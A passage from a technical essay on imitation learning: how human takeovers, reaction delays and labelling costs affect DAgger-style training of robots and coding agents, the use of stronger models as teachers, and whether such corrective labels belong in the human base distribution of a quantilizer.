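If every pilot in the example takes over by the time the drone is two metres from the trunk and turns away, there are no labels from any closer. Successful supervision protects the drone, but it leaves the strangest states unlabelled, and those are the states where labels would most help an unsupervised policy.

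The states in a takeover also become less strange as it goes on. A three-second takeover at ten commands a second yields 30 examples, but only the first comes from a state that the learner reached entirely by itself. By the thirtieth, the pilot may be back in open air, which the original demonstrations already covered. DAgger's guarantee depends on labels from the states the learner visits, so it doesn't apply to takeovers. Spencer and colleagues show that when a learner trains on takeovers alone, the only remaining guarantee is about how well it copies the recoveries.

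They also varied how readily a simulated expert intervened. When the expert intervened at the slightest error, the learner needed more labels because it was kept out of the varied states it would have learned most from. When the expert hardly ever intervened, the learner had almost nothing to learn from. A moderate threshold for intervening worked best in the simulation, but people can't set their own thresholds precisely, and two teachers will probably have different ones.

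### How late is a takeover?

Even a person who wants to step in at once needs time. Research on drivers taking back control from an automated car gives some idea of how much. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and measured the time from a warning or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the 520 average times reported for different conditions was 2.72 seconds.

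Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so takeover time isn't a fixed human reaction time. The longest average came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and presumably saw no need to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency.

Someone supervising a robot is most like a driver using partial automation, who has to keep watching the road. Those drivers had a mean delay of 2.14 seconds, which is long enough for 21 commands at ten commands a second. In one of the simulations by Kelly and colleagues, the car started at 4 to 5 metres a second, so it would travel about 9 to 11 metres before a driver with this delay responded. The obstacles were about 30 metres apart.

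A robot's teacher may well take over faster than the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review. They left out studies in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, and nearly all the studies they included used simulators. A later review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), calculated a mean takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, though the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

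However, supervisors may take longer to respond than the 2019 results suggest. In their slides on those results, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that the times are averages and that individual drivers could have taken much longer. Timing in such studies also starts at a definite event, whereas a policy's mistake often begins as a slight drift, which the supervisor has to notice before their reaction time starts. Some supervisors also see the mistake but wait to find out whether the program will recover.

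The drone pilot's slow reactions produced wrong labels. HG-DAgger records nothing until the person has control, so a slow reaction leaves labels missing instead. This is an improvement, because a learner can sometimes fill a gap from similar states but will copy a wrong label. However, the missing labels always come from the first second or so of each mistake, when a small correction would have been enough.

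The first actions after a takeover may also be unusual. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with very little time to take over tend to overreact. A sudden wrench of the wheel is still human behaviour, and it may be exactly how a person would react if placed in that state without warning, but the training data usually don't include how much warning the person had.

Practice affects takeovers as well as labels. Drivers' second takeover in an experiment was on average one second faster than their first.

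### Nudging a robot that keeps moving

The handle that Xu and colleagues built for their robot arm avoids an abrupt change of control, because the policy keeps running while the person pushes. The software records the push as an addition to the policy's command:

executed action = policy's action + human's correction.

A second, much smaller policy learns to predict the corrections, and the robot adds these predictions to the output of the original policy, which stays unchanged. The second policy also uses a force sensor, so it can learn how hard to press.

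The researchers tested this on two tasks that depend on touch, standing books upright on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. The original policy succeeded 40% of the time with the books and 20% with the belt. After 50 episodes with corrections, the success rates were 100% and 70%. The researchers also trained the same kind of second policy on takeovers, using the same handle but switching off the original policy during each correction. This version's success rates were 45 percentage points lower on the books and 30 lower on the belt, and it sometimes made large, jerky movements that made the attempt fail. Each version had only 20 trials, but the differences are large.

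The data here record a joint action. The person feels where the policy is moving the arm and pushes in response, so a different policy would draw different pushes. Large corrections also take effort, because the arm resists with a stiffness of about 1,000 newtons per metre. Holding it one centimetre off course takes about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, and holding it five centimetres off takes about 50. Xu and colleagues see this resistance as an advantage, because large corrections can carry the robot into unfamiliar states. But the resulting movement may be one that neither the policy nor the person would have chosen alone. Suppose the policy is moving the arm 10 millimetres to the left, and the person would have moved it 5 millimetres to the right. The person may push only until it moves 2 millimetres to the left, because that is enough to save the attempt.

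Stretches without a push enter the data as corrections of zero, so here too the person's tolerance counts as approval. The best results also came without a real DAgger loop. The researchers collected all the corrections while only the original policy was running, so the person never responded to states that the improved robot reached. When they instead updated the second policy every ten episodes, the person had to push harder and harder, and the final version always failed on the books.

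### Labels that no human gave

Two methods from the autumn of 2026 start with takeovers and then fill in the states around them by computer.

Long takeovers tend to leave the states the policy visits, a problem that *Policy-Calibrated DAgger*, from September, addresses with synthetic recoveries. The method uses the policy's predictions to estimate how far it typically strays from the expert's recorded path, then generates states scattered within about that distance of the path. For each state, a simple controller computes a smooth movement back to a point slightly further along the path, with accelerations no greater than those in the demonstrations. The policy trains on these recoveries together with the recorded takeovers.

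The method did best on the task where ordinary takeovers helped least, a realistic simulation of a robot arm reaching for a lever in a cramped engine room. Cloning succeeded 58.0% of the time. One round of HG-DAgger left this almost unchanged at 57.4%, while the version with invented recoveries reached 68.8%, then fell to 63.4% after a second round. Most failures were collisions within the first second, and takeovers provided little data about those. The expert in these tests was a path-planning program that could detect when the next movement would cause a collision. A human supervisor with the reaction delays found in driving research would probably have missed most of these early collisions.

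A program played the expert in these tests, so the data contain no human behaviour. If a person did the takeovers, the data on the path would come from that person, and the data everywhere around it would come from the controller. The person would influence the surrounding states only by determining where the robot returns to. This assumes that people who stray from their route go straight back to it, but someone a few centimetres off might well prefer a new one.

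The other method, SeRA, reuses the long stretches in which the robot acted without any human correction. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) proposes letting later versions of the policy label these old recordings, since those versions have learned from more human corrections. The software accepts a label only if at least ten later versions are available and their answers nearly agree. The learner doesn't have to match an accepted label exactly, but may choose any action that is no further from it than the robot's original action was.

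On a real robot that picked two tomatoes and put them in a bowl, a policy trained on demonstrations and complete stretches of human correction succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. Adding recordings in which the human controlled only part of a short sequence raised this to 12, and adding the computed labels raised it to 16. With so few trials, the increase from 12 to 16 could easily be luck, but most of the simulated tasks, which used a program as the teacher, also showed gains.

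In the tomato task, the human supplied 12,000 demonstration samples and 5,700 correction samples. SeRA added 12,905 samples from the robot's own runs, and 8,314 of those contained no human action. So a program alone labeled about 27% of the final training data.

Removing the check for agreement cut the success rate on a simulated assembly task from 98.9% to 9.5%. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the later versions can share an error. These versions all learned from largely the same corrections. Where no human ever stepped in, their agreement shows only that they extrapolate in the same way, and the labels are the program's estimate of what its teacher would have done.

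### Takeovers in large robot models

Companies and laboratories now also use takeovers to train large models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The corrections become a small part of a very mixed dataset. In *ConRFT* (2025), a human operator takes control when the robot gets stuck or is about to damage something, and the software stores the operator's actions together with the original demonstrations. The learner then trains on a rescue from a near-collision as another example of how to do the task.

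In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence train a model on human demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and takeovers by expert operators. A second model estimates how many steps remain until the task succeeds. If an action improves the expected outcome by more than a set amount, the software tags it as positive, and otherwise as negative. The robot's model learns to produce both kinds of action, and the researchers ask it for positive ones when they run it.

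Human corrections skip this test and always get the positive tag. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. But they also write that taking over disrupts the task and that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that interventions often made things worse, so exempting corrections from the test could matter, although that study had different operators and tasks.

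On some of the hardest tasks, the approach more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The researchers want the robot to become faster and more reliable than a human operator, so they have no reason to keep its behaviour human. They describe their training data as coming from a mixture of human behaviour and earlier versions of the robot's own policy. The tags favour actions that led to quick success, whether a human or the robot took them, and the robot's better actions get the same positive tag as the operators' corrections. To recover the human behaviour, a designer would need a separate record of who was in control at every step.

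## What do the labels cost over a long task, and who ends up giving them?

Suppose a half-trained policy attempts a 1,000-step task 60 times, and a person labels every step. The 60,000 labels take about 33 hours at two seconds each. If the same person instead did the task 60 times at ten steps a second, they would record 60,000 actions in 100 minutes. On these numbers, one corrective label takes as long as 20 recorded actions.

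The ratio depends heavily on how people give the labels. The drone pilot moved a joystick while a recording played at a third of normal speed, so each label took 0.3 seconds rather than 0.1, and 60,000 of them would take five hours. Someone who must study one still image at a time may well need two seconds or more per label. For a program that repairs software, where the state is a long history of commands and results, a single label could take minutes.

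DAgger's theoretical guarantee requires far more labels. It holds after roughly uT rounds, where u is the recovery cost and T the horizon. With u = 10 and T = 1,000, that is 10,000 rounds. An expert who labelled one whole run per round would give 10 million labels and work around the clock for more than seven months. Yet the drone needed only three rounds, and the kart in the original experiments stopped falling off its track after 15. These results are consistent with the theory, which gives a number of rounds that is enough even in bad cases, but people who stop after three rounds are relying on their tests rather than on the theorem.

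### One label per run

Foster and colleagues' proof that no interactive method beats cloning on every problem counts whole runs, so a run that the expert labels from start to finish costs the same as a demonstration. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, which first appeared in 2024 and which they revised in December 2025, Yichen Li and Chicheng Zhang answer that result by counting individual labels instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER (State-wise DAgger), asks for only one label per run:

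1. The current policy does the task from start to finish.
2. The software picks one step of that run at random.
3. The expert labels the state at that step.
4. The learner updates its policy, and the next run begins.

After N labels there are N policies, and the finished system picks one at random at the start of each task and uses it throughout.

Asking for so few labels per run reduces the total needed because the learner can use each one immediately. If an expert labels all 1,000 steps of a run before the learner updates, every label corrects the same outdated policy. Li and Zhang say this can multiply the number of labels needed by as much as the horizon, which is the number of steps in a run.

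They measure success by reward instead of cost. Let H be the horizon, R the most reward that a run can earn, μ the recovery cost and B the number of candidate policies. STAGGER's shortfall, meaning the reward it loses compared with the expert, is then at most about

μH log(B) / N.

(This leaves out a small term for the chance that the bound fails.) For cloning, the corresponding bound with M recorded runs is about R log(B) / M. To compare the two fairly, let C be the price of one interactive label in recorded actions. The price of N labels then buys CN recorded actions, or CN/H whole runs, and cloning's bound becomes

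RH log(B) / (CN).

H, N and log(B) appear in both bounds and cancel. STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/μ.

In a task with H = R = 1,000, each step can earn one unit of reward. If μ = 10, then R/μ = 100, and a label is worth buying even if it costs dozens of times as much as a recorded action. If μ = 200, then R/μ = 5, and a label that costs 20 times as much as a recorded action is not worth buying.

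Suppose there are about 500 million candidate policies, which makes log(B) about 20, and the designer will accept a shortfall of 10 units out of 1,000. Cloning then needs 2,000 demonstrations, which take 56 hours at ten steps a second. At two seconds per label, STAGGER needs 11 hours for 20,000 labels if μ = 10, and 222 hours for 400,000 labels if μ = 200. These figures come from upper limits with constants ignored, so a real project could take a very different amount of time.

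This calculation leaves out the machine's time because Li and Zhang don't count the effort of running the policy. Twenty thousand labels require 20,000 complete runs. This hardly matters in a simulator, but at 100 seconds per run a real drone would spend 23 days in the air, compared with 56 hours for the demonstrations, and it would crash into trees on some of the early flights.

Single steps can also be hard to label out of context. In the drone study, the labels that took the least effort came in a continuous stream, as the pilot followed a moving picture. A pilot who sees one frame from the middle of a flight can't tell how the drone is drifting, and would need to watch the seconds before it as well. Li and Zhang mention that correcting a short stretch may take less effort than labeling each of its states separately, but they leave estimating that effort to later work.

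Li and Zhang's experiments used four simulated bodies that learn to walk, hop or run, with 1,000 steps per run. The experts were small neural networks that had already learned the task. With half as many labels as cloning had recorded actions, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several of the bodies, with smaller gains on the easier ones. For one of the harder bodies, Li and Zhang suggest that labels would still be worthwhile if each took three times as much effort as a recorded action. That ratio is roughly the drone pilot's, but far below 20.

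### Where the price is highest

The proof assumes that the expert is deterministic, always giving the same answer in the same state, and that one of the candidate policies is exactly the expert's. A driver who brakes 55% of the time and swerves 45% of the time in the same state violates the first assumption. A person steering by eye probably violates the second as well.

The recovery cost μ is a bigger difficulty because it is a worst case over every state and action. It is large if there is even one state where a single wrong command makes a crash unavoidable. If that crash loses the whole reward, μ equals R and R/μ is 1. In Li and Zhang's accounting, a label costs at least as much as a recorded action, so the comparison can't favour labels in that case. This is pessimistic, because the policy may hardly ever visit that state and the bound doesn't account for how often it does.

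C also varies from state to state. Suppose that eight images out of nine show open air and take the pilot one second each to label, while the ninth shows a trunk at close range and takes ten. The average is two seconds, which gives the ratio of 20 used above. If a learner requests labels only for trunks, each label takes ten seconds, as long as recording 100 actions. That removes the advantage labels had at μ = 10, unless the learner needs far fewer of them. Unreached states are likely to take longer to label because people have to think harder about them, and they are often the states where recovery is most difficult.

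But a label in an unreached state can be much more useful than an ordinary one. Li and Zhang built an example to show this, using a second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER. It first discards every candidate policy that disagrees with any recorded demonstration, then requests labels one at a time as before.

The example resembles a walk along a cliff. The edge has 200 states, where any wrong step is fatal. Every so often the expert slips from the edge onto a safe slope, which has 1,000 states, and climbs back. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, where the learner stays stuck until the run ends unless it knows the way out. The expert never takes a wrong step, so it never reaches the rest area.

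Cloning does badly here because no demonstration shows the way out of the rest area. To avoid getting stuck, the learner must have learned the right step almost everywhere on the slope, and in the simulation it still performed poorly when the recordings covered 80% of the slope. Plain STAGGER starts untrained, falls off the cliff, and takes a long time to learn the edge. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from the recordings, then enters the rest area and gets one expert label there. After that, a wrong step on the slope no longer matters much.

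So a single label in a state that the expert never reaches can replace many demonstrations. But like the example by Foster and colleagues, this example assumes that the expert knows what to do in a state they have never visited.

Mixing labels with recorded actions still helped on the four simulated bodies, where no single state mattered as much. When each label counted twice as much against the budget as a recorded action, a suitable mixture did better than using the whole budget on either one.

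### Letting the learner decide when to ask

STAGGER randomly samples the states it asks a person to label from those the policy visits, and most of them teach the learner little. A person could save more time by labeling only the states where the learner is likely to go wrong. In HG-DAgger, the human decides when to intervene, but has to watch the whole run to do so. Several newer methods let the software decide, so the human can do something else until it requests help.

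One way to decide when the expert should take over is to measure how unfamiliar the current state is. RND-DAgger, introduced in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024), does this with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights, so its output for each state is arbitrary but consistent. The second is trained to predict that output, using only states from the training data, so its error is small in familiar states and large in unfamiliar ones. When the error passes a threshold (twice its average on the training data, in the paper's experiments), the expert takes the controls. The learner gets them back only after the state has looked familiar for a set number of steps, which prevents frequent, very short takeovers.

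Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, set the boundary for expert takeover in advance. From the expert's runs they compute, for each moment of the task, a region that should contain the expert's state with high probability. Together, these regions form a tube through the space of possible states. The learner may act differently from the expert as long as it stays well inside the tube; otherwise the expert takes over. The check depends on how far into the task the learner is, because a state that is normal at step 500 may be well outside the tube at step 50.

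Both groups compared their method with two older ones. LazyDAgger calls the expert when the learner's action probably differs a lot from the expert's, and returns control to the learner only once the difference is much smaller. EnsembleDAgger trains several policies and also calls the expert when these policies disagree with each other. The table shows how many times control passed to the expert, or between expert and learner.

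| Study and task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biré and colleagues: car race | 3,437 | 2,785 | 368 |
| Biré and colleagues: maze | 1,238 | 2,871 | 1,214 |
| Biré and colleagues: two-legged runner | 312 | 1,452 | 708 |
| Lemmel and colleagues: balancing a pole | 1,426 | 284 | 32 |
| Lemmel and colleagues: two-legged runner | 536 | 109 | 84 |

The first study counts handovers throughout training, while the second counts them only until the learner could do the task alone, so rows from different studies aren't comparable. The reduction in handovers is large on some tasks and absent on others. On the runner, RND-DAgger needed more than twice as many handovers as LazyDAgger. TubeDAgger needed the fewest there, but its policy earned less reward than the other two (about 9,100, against 10,200 and 10,800). An appendix to the TubeDAgger paper gives different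 counts for the same tasks, but TubeDAgger's are still the lowest.

Fewer handovers don't necessarily mean fewer labels. In the study by Biré and colleagues, each round of these methods continues until the expert has supplied a fixed number of actions. So although RND-DAgger interrupted its expert about a ninth as often as LazyDAgger in the car race, the interruptions were longer and the expert did as much driving. Fewer interruptions are still a benefit, since people find constant switching tiring and bad for their control of the car.

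As Biré and colleagues ran them, both older methods in the comparison decide whether to call the expert by comparing the learner's action with the expert's at every step. A program can supply those actions without human effort, but a human would have to label every step to find out which labels were worth requesting.

Biré and colleagues ran a smaller trial of the car race with a human expert. They left out the older methods because people found it unintuitive to give actions while the program was driving, much as the drone pilot had, and compared RND-DAgger with HG-DAgger. The two reached similar performance from a similar number of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took much less of the expert's time, since the car could drive faster than real time while nobody watched. However, the expert has to take control immediately when called. A game can pause to allow for this, but on a real road,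 a driver who has been watching needs a couple of seconds to take over from an automated car, and one who has been reading email presumably needs more.

TubeDAgger also requires a lot of work from the expert before interactive training begins. It builds its tube from batches of 512 starting states, and the expert must complete a run from each one. The experts in these tests were trained networks, which could do this easily. A person whose runs last 100 seconds would need about 14 hours for the first batch.

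### Asking with a plan in hand

A learner can also make its questions easier to answer. In *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025), the robot shows the teacher its planned action when it is unsure. Its actions are fairly large, such as picking up a particular bolt and putting it in a particular place, so a plan fits in one picture. The teacher can accept the plan, or reject it and mark the right action. If the plan is wrong but would make sense under another instruction, the teacher can change the instruction instead. For example, if the robot is supposed to pick the red bolt but plans to pick the yellow one, the teacher can change the instruction to "yellow" and keep the plan as a correct example.

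The designer sets a target, for example that the robot should ask before 90% of its bad plans. The software then adjusts the level of uncertainty at which the robot asks. An older method, ThriftyDAgger, has the robot ask when a state looks novel or risky, but Luijkx and colleagues describe it as targeting a fixed rate of questions, however good the learner has become.

In a 45-minute video of one experiment, where a real robot put bolts into a model engine, the teacher took an average of 3.7 seconds to accept a plan, 7.5 seconds to change the instruction, and 7.0 seconds to mark the right action. Including the time for the robot to look, move and reset, an accepted plan took about 37 seconds and a marked action about 40. Changing the instruction still took only about eight seconds, because the robot doesn't carry out the plan then.

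These timings help correct the two seconds assumed at the start. If the teacher can leave while the robot moves, accepting a plan takes about half as long as marking an action. If the teacher has to wait, it saves only 3 seconds in 40, because most of the time is spent waiting for the robot's arm. Luijkx and colleagues also compared methods under different assumptions about how much effort each kind of answer takes. When marking actions accounts for most of the effort, their method has a clear advantage over its rivals. When all three kinds of answer take equal effort, their method requires the most effort during training, although its policies still cope better with objects that the instructions never mentioned.

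Accepted plans also add the learner's behaviour to the data, rather than the teacher's. In the later stages of the bolt task, most of the new examples were accepted plans. Like the stretches of driving that a supervisor lets pass, these examples show only what the person tolerated.

### The hardest questions go to the human

Collecting labels only in strange states changes the proportion that are wrong as well as the total number. Suppose that 1% of the states a policy visits are strange, and that people's labels differ from what they would really do in 5% of ordinary states and 30% of strange ones. (These figures are invented, as nobody has measured the real ones.) Labeling a random sample of the visited states would then produce 5.25% wrong labels, compared with 30% if only strange states were labeled.

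This may not matter for the policy's performance. The strange states still make up 1% of the states it visits, and bad labels there do limited damage unless the mistakes are very serious. It is a problem for anyone who wants to treat the labels as a sample of human behaviour, because the software has filtered out nearly all the states where a person's answer is easy and well practised. TubeDAgger does this almost by definition, since the edge of its tube estimates where the expert's own behaviour ends, and it calls the expert to collect actions from outside the tube.

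The filter also removes the means of checking the labels. Researchers can check a person's labels in ordinary states against recordings of the same person doing the task, but a learner that filters out those states collects no labels there to compare.

Luijkx and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they set the threshold for asking. Their robot mostly got answers about plans it was unsure of, so it had little evidence on how often its confident plans were wrong. They therefore had the learner ask some questions at random (10 to 20% of the time) and estimated the missing answers. In a test on handwritten digits, where the target was to query 90% of the mistakes, the full method queried 89.9% of them. Without the estimates, it queried only 62.8%. Random questions would be just as useful for checking whether people's labels are faithful, and at these rates they add little work.

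### Programs in the expert's chair

Most of the evidence about saving human effort comes from experiments without humans. Li and Zhang and Lemmel and colleagues used trained networks as experts. In the maze, Biré and colleagues used a route planner that can find a path from any position. In the simulated tasks of Luijkx and colleagues, the "teacher" judged a plan by carrying it out and then rewinding the simulation, a good check that no person could make. Biré and colleagues explain that repeating every experiment many times with people would take too long and cost too much.

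It has been normal for a planner to give the labels since the first DAgger paper, which used one for Super Mario. Training a policy to copy a planner can be useful because the planner often needs information or computing time that the finished policy won't have.

Until recently, planners could replace the human expert only in tasks with a clear goal and a simulator. Large language models can work out what to do next where planners couldn't, such as when a programmer has spent 20 minutes looking for a bug in the wrong file. They have taken over as the expert in that kind of work.

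### Stronger models correcting weaker ones

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a larger one, the teacher. In its simplest form, it is behavioural cloning on recordings of the teacher's runs. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) notes that developers can filter and reuse these recordings, but that they cover only the histories the teacher produced. The student can therefore drift as the drone did.

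In on-policy distillation, the student does the task and the teacher grades it. *TurnOPD* (2026) describes the version for tasks with many turns, in which the student issues a command, reads the result and issues another. The teacher, which doesn't change during training, goes over the student's text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the software compares how likely the two models thought it was:

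score = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Suppose the student opened the wrong file, and it had given that choice a probability of 0.5 while the teacher gives it 0.05. The score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the choice less likely. If the teacher had given it a probability of 0.8, the score would have been about +0.5.

This procedure trains on the student's own actions, each labeled with the probability the teacher assigns to it, and nobody names a correct action. A human could hardly be the teacher, because people can't say whether they would have typed a word with probability 0.05 or 0.005. Li and colleagues point out that the companies behind closed models don't provide the probabilities this method needs. Their own DAgger-style training needs only the command the teacher would have issued at each turn.

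They used a teacher with 30 billion parameters and 2,338 training tasks. Besides the 4-billion-parameter student described earlier, they trained one with 8 billion, which solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set of real software bugs. On-policy distillation, the best competing method, reached 26.2%. If each training task took 30 turns and a programmer needed five minutes to read the history and write the next command, one pass through the tasks would need about 70,000 labels and nearly three years of full-time work. That makes a human expert in the DAgger loop impractical for this kind of task.

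### Handing over at a random turn

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to a takeover. The student model starts to repair a bug. At a random turn within the first 30, the software replaces it with a stronger model, the expert, which receives the whole history and continues to the end. In one example, the student spends 29 turns failing to locate the bug. The expert then finds it, writes a repair, tests it and submits it.

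The researchers keep a run only if the repair passes the project's tests, and they train the student only on the expert's part. They also discard runs in which a model repeats exactly the same command three times in a row or reads files 20 or more times in a row. Small models often fall into such loops, and a few of these runs in the training data can badly damage the student, even if the repairs eventually worked.

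They tried this with two students, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Compared with training on complete runs by the expert, the corrections raised the number of bugs solved in SWE-bench Verified by 14% for the smaller student and 13% for the larger one. These are relative gains, so a model that solved 20 bugs in 100 before would solve about 23 after. Their best 7-billion-parameter model solved 20.8% of the bugs, and their best 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.0%. Training a student on its own successful runs could make it worse.

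DAgger's guarantee doesn't carry over, as Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge, because the expert has steered towards the states where it takes its later turns. But a random handover avoids the bias towards cautious people that affects a human supervisor's takeovers, because the expert gets control whether or not it would have asked for it. The expert's first few actions would therefore be a fair sample of how it behaves when placed in the student's states, if the researchers kept every run. They keep only successful runs, so the data show what the expert does in those states only when the run succeeds.

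The software rewrites the history into the expert model's usual format without saying that another model wrote it, so the expert appears to have made those 29 useless moves itself. A human drone pilot who is handed the controls in front of a tree knows that somebody else flew there, and may be more suspicious of the route than of their own flying. It isn't clear whether knowing that someone else acted first leads to better corrections, but it would be easy to test by adding one sentence to the history.

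### Teachers have unreached states too

When a model replaces the human expert, it is still unclear how useful its labels are in states it would never reach itself. A long, muddled history produced by a weaker model is unlike those a teacher model normally encounters.

*Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) treats the teacher's feedback on the later part of a student's run as unreliable, particularly early in training. The teacher therefore grades only the beginning of each run at first, and the graded part grows as the student improves. For example, training might start with the first 1,000 tokens and add another 1,000 after every 50 updates, reaching token 8,000 after 350 updates. By then the student's histories should look more like the teacher's own.

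*Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) uses a schedule that starts from the end of the task. The software replays most of a successful run and lets the student finish it. In a 20-turn run, the student might at first do only the last two turns, then the last five, and eventually the whole task. Early in training, the student therefore starts from positions that a successful run passed through and has few turns in which to drift away from it.

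Both schedules keep the teacher away from the strangest states while the student is weak. Li and colleagues do much the same by letting the teacher act in most turns early in training and in fewer later. Lauffer and colleagues' filter against loops has a similar effect. It discards histories in which somebody has read the same few files 20 times in a row, which are a clear case of states no human would reach. So the data from these methods probably cover fewer strange states than the phrase "on the student's own states" suggests.

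### More coverage, fewer humans

The main advantage of model teachers is quantity. Developers can use them to label tens of thousands of states per round, including states that a person would need to read about for several minutes before forming an opinion. Developers can also put a model into exactly the same state 100 times and see how its answers vary, which is impossible with a human, who remembers the first attempt. This lets researchers measure a model's placement behaviour directly.

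The drawback of using a model as the teacher is that its labels record what the model would do, not what a person would do. Language models learn first from text that people wrote, so the teacher's next command may often be one that a programmer would have chosen. But the published results don't measure this. They count bugs fixed, and a command can help fix a bug even if no programmer would have chosen it. Behaviour can also move further from that of people each time a new model learns from an earlier one. The 7-billion-parameter student of Lauffer and colleagues had already learned from 5,000 recorded runs by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it took corrections from another model.

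Developers could check the teacher's labels against programmers' on a sample. If programmers labelled 400 states, chosen at random from those the teacher had labelled, the measured share of disagreements would be accurate to within about five percentage points. At five minutes per label, this would take 33 hours, as long as the 60,000 quick labels at the start. Someone would have to decide when two differently worded commands amount to the same action, and two programmers would need to label some of the same states, since they won't always agree. The check would still compare the teacher only with what programmers advise, and to compare it with what they do, the developers would have to give them the student's half-finished work and let them continue it.

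## Should such labels enter a human base distribution?

A developer who wants a better drone can train it on corrective labels and test the result. The designer of a quantilizer also has to consider where the labels came from, because a human base distribution is used for human behaviour's long record of being fairly safe. A label from a state humans don't reach isn't part of that record. It may show what a person would do there, or only what they advise, and some labels come from a stronger model instead of a person. How much this matters depends on how the quantilizer's guarantee works.

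### Where the bound comes from

Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution, where an option is a single action or a whole trajectory. A quantilizer ranks the options by score and goes down the list until their total probability under D reaches or exceeds q. It picks each option above that cut-off with probability D(a)/q, and the option at the cut-off with the remaining probability. For example, if people take the best-scoring route through a forest 4% of the time and the second-best 20% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the best route 40% of the time and the second-best 60%.

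So the quantilizer's probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be a cost that is never negative, and that the score may leave out completely. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = E_D[c]/q.

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor proved this when she introduced quantilizers. According to MIRI, she also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit cost in this way.

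Carey restates the theorems by splitting what the designers want into the score they wrote down and everything they left out. Suppose the left-out part can only make things worse, and lowers the true performance of human runs by k points on average. The quantilizer's average true performance is then at least its average score minus k/q. With k = 0.5 and q = 0.1, it loses at most 5 points on average to what the score leaves out, so a quantilizer that outscores people by 20 points still does much better than they do. But a strategy that gives any probability to an option with D(a) = 0 can lose an unlimited amount, because the human average doesn't limit how bad that option can be.

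The blog post *When to use quantilization* argues that k should be small because teachers may forget some failures when they write the score, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This reasoning doesn't extend to states people never reach, because they make no mistakes there and so have had no chance to notice which failures the score should include.

The bound also applies only to a single draw. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and compounding could explain why. A system that chooses every step from the top tenth can make a particular sequence up to ten times likelier with each step. After three steps the factor is up to 1,000, so a human cost of 0.001 gives a limit of 1. From here on, "option" therefore means a whole trajectory.

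### The bound applies to the learned distribution

In practice, a quantilizer samples from a learned model of human trajectories. D in the bound is therefore the learned distribution, and its average cost can be much higher than that of the people the model imitates.

A good fit to the human data doesn't rule this out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives an example with one yes-or-no choice. The person never chooses yes, the imitator outputs yes with very small probability, and a third system copies the imitator exactly. The imitator closely matches the person, but the third system's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the person, which is the measure the paper uses, is infinite because the system sometimes outputs yes and the person never does. A quantilizer can make this worse. If the imitator outputs yes 1% of the time and yes scores higher than no, a quantilizer with q =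 0.01 outputs yes every time.

Unreached states are a likely place for such errors. Let p be the share of the learned model's trajectories that leave the states people visit. The average cost of the base is then

(1 − p) × cost inside + p × cost outside.

Suppose that cost runs from 0 to 1, that trajectories which stay inside cost 0.001 on average, as human ones do, and that 2% of the model's trajectories leave. With q = 0.1, the limits are:

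| Base distribution | Cost of trajectories that leave | Average cost | Limit for the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, without corrective labels | 0.5 | 0.01098 | about 0.11 |
| Learned, with corrective labels | 0.05 | 0.00198 | about 0.02 |
| True human distribution | none leave | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With these invented numbers, the labels remove nearly all the extra cost. But the 2% of trajectories that leave still account for half of the average cost in the second row, so half of the limit depends on the 0.05 figure.

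The 0.05 needs different evidence from the 0.001. Suppose a cost of 1 means a crash and 0 means no crash. If people have done the task 3,000 times without crashing, a designer can be 95% confident that their crash rate is below about 0.001. More human runs can't support the 0.05, because they don't contain the states in question. The designer has to run the trained policy and observe what happens when it leaves the states people reach. Sixty departures without a crash would support a figure of 0.05, and if the policy departs in 2% of runs, observing sixty takes about 3,000 runs. Retraining on another round of labels changes the policy, so strictly speaking the designer has to repeat the test.

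That is a test of skill, and it may be adequate for a drone, but it covers only the costs that somebody thought to measure. Human behaviour is attractive as a base because people have acted for a long time without causing most kinds of disaster, including kinds that nobody has listed. If designers could measure every cost well enough to test for it, they could put those costs into the score and would hardly need a quantilizer. So trust in the labelled part of the base rests on evidence that the labeller and the policy are good at recovering from bad states, while trust in the rest comes from a history of safe behaviour.

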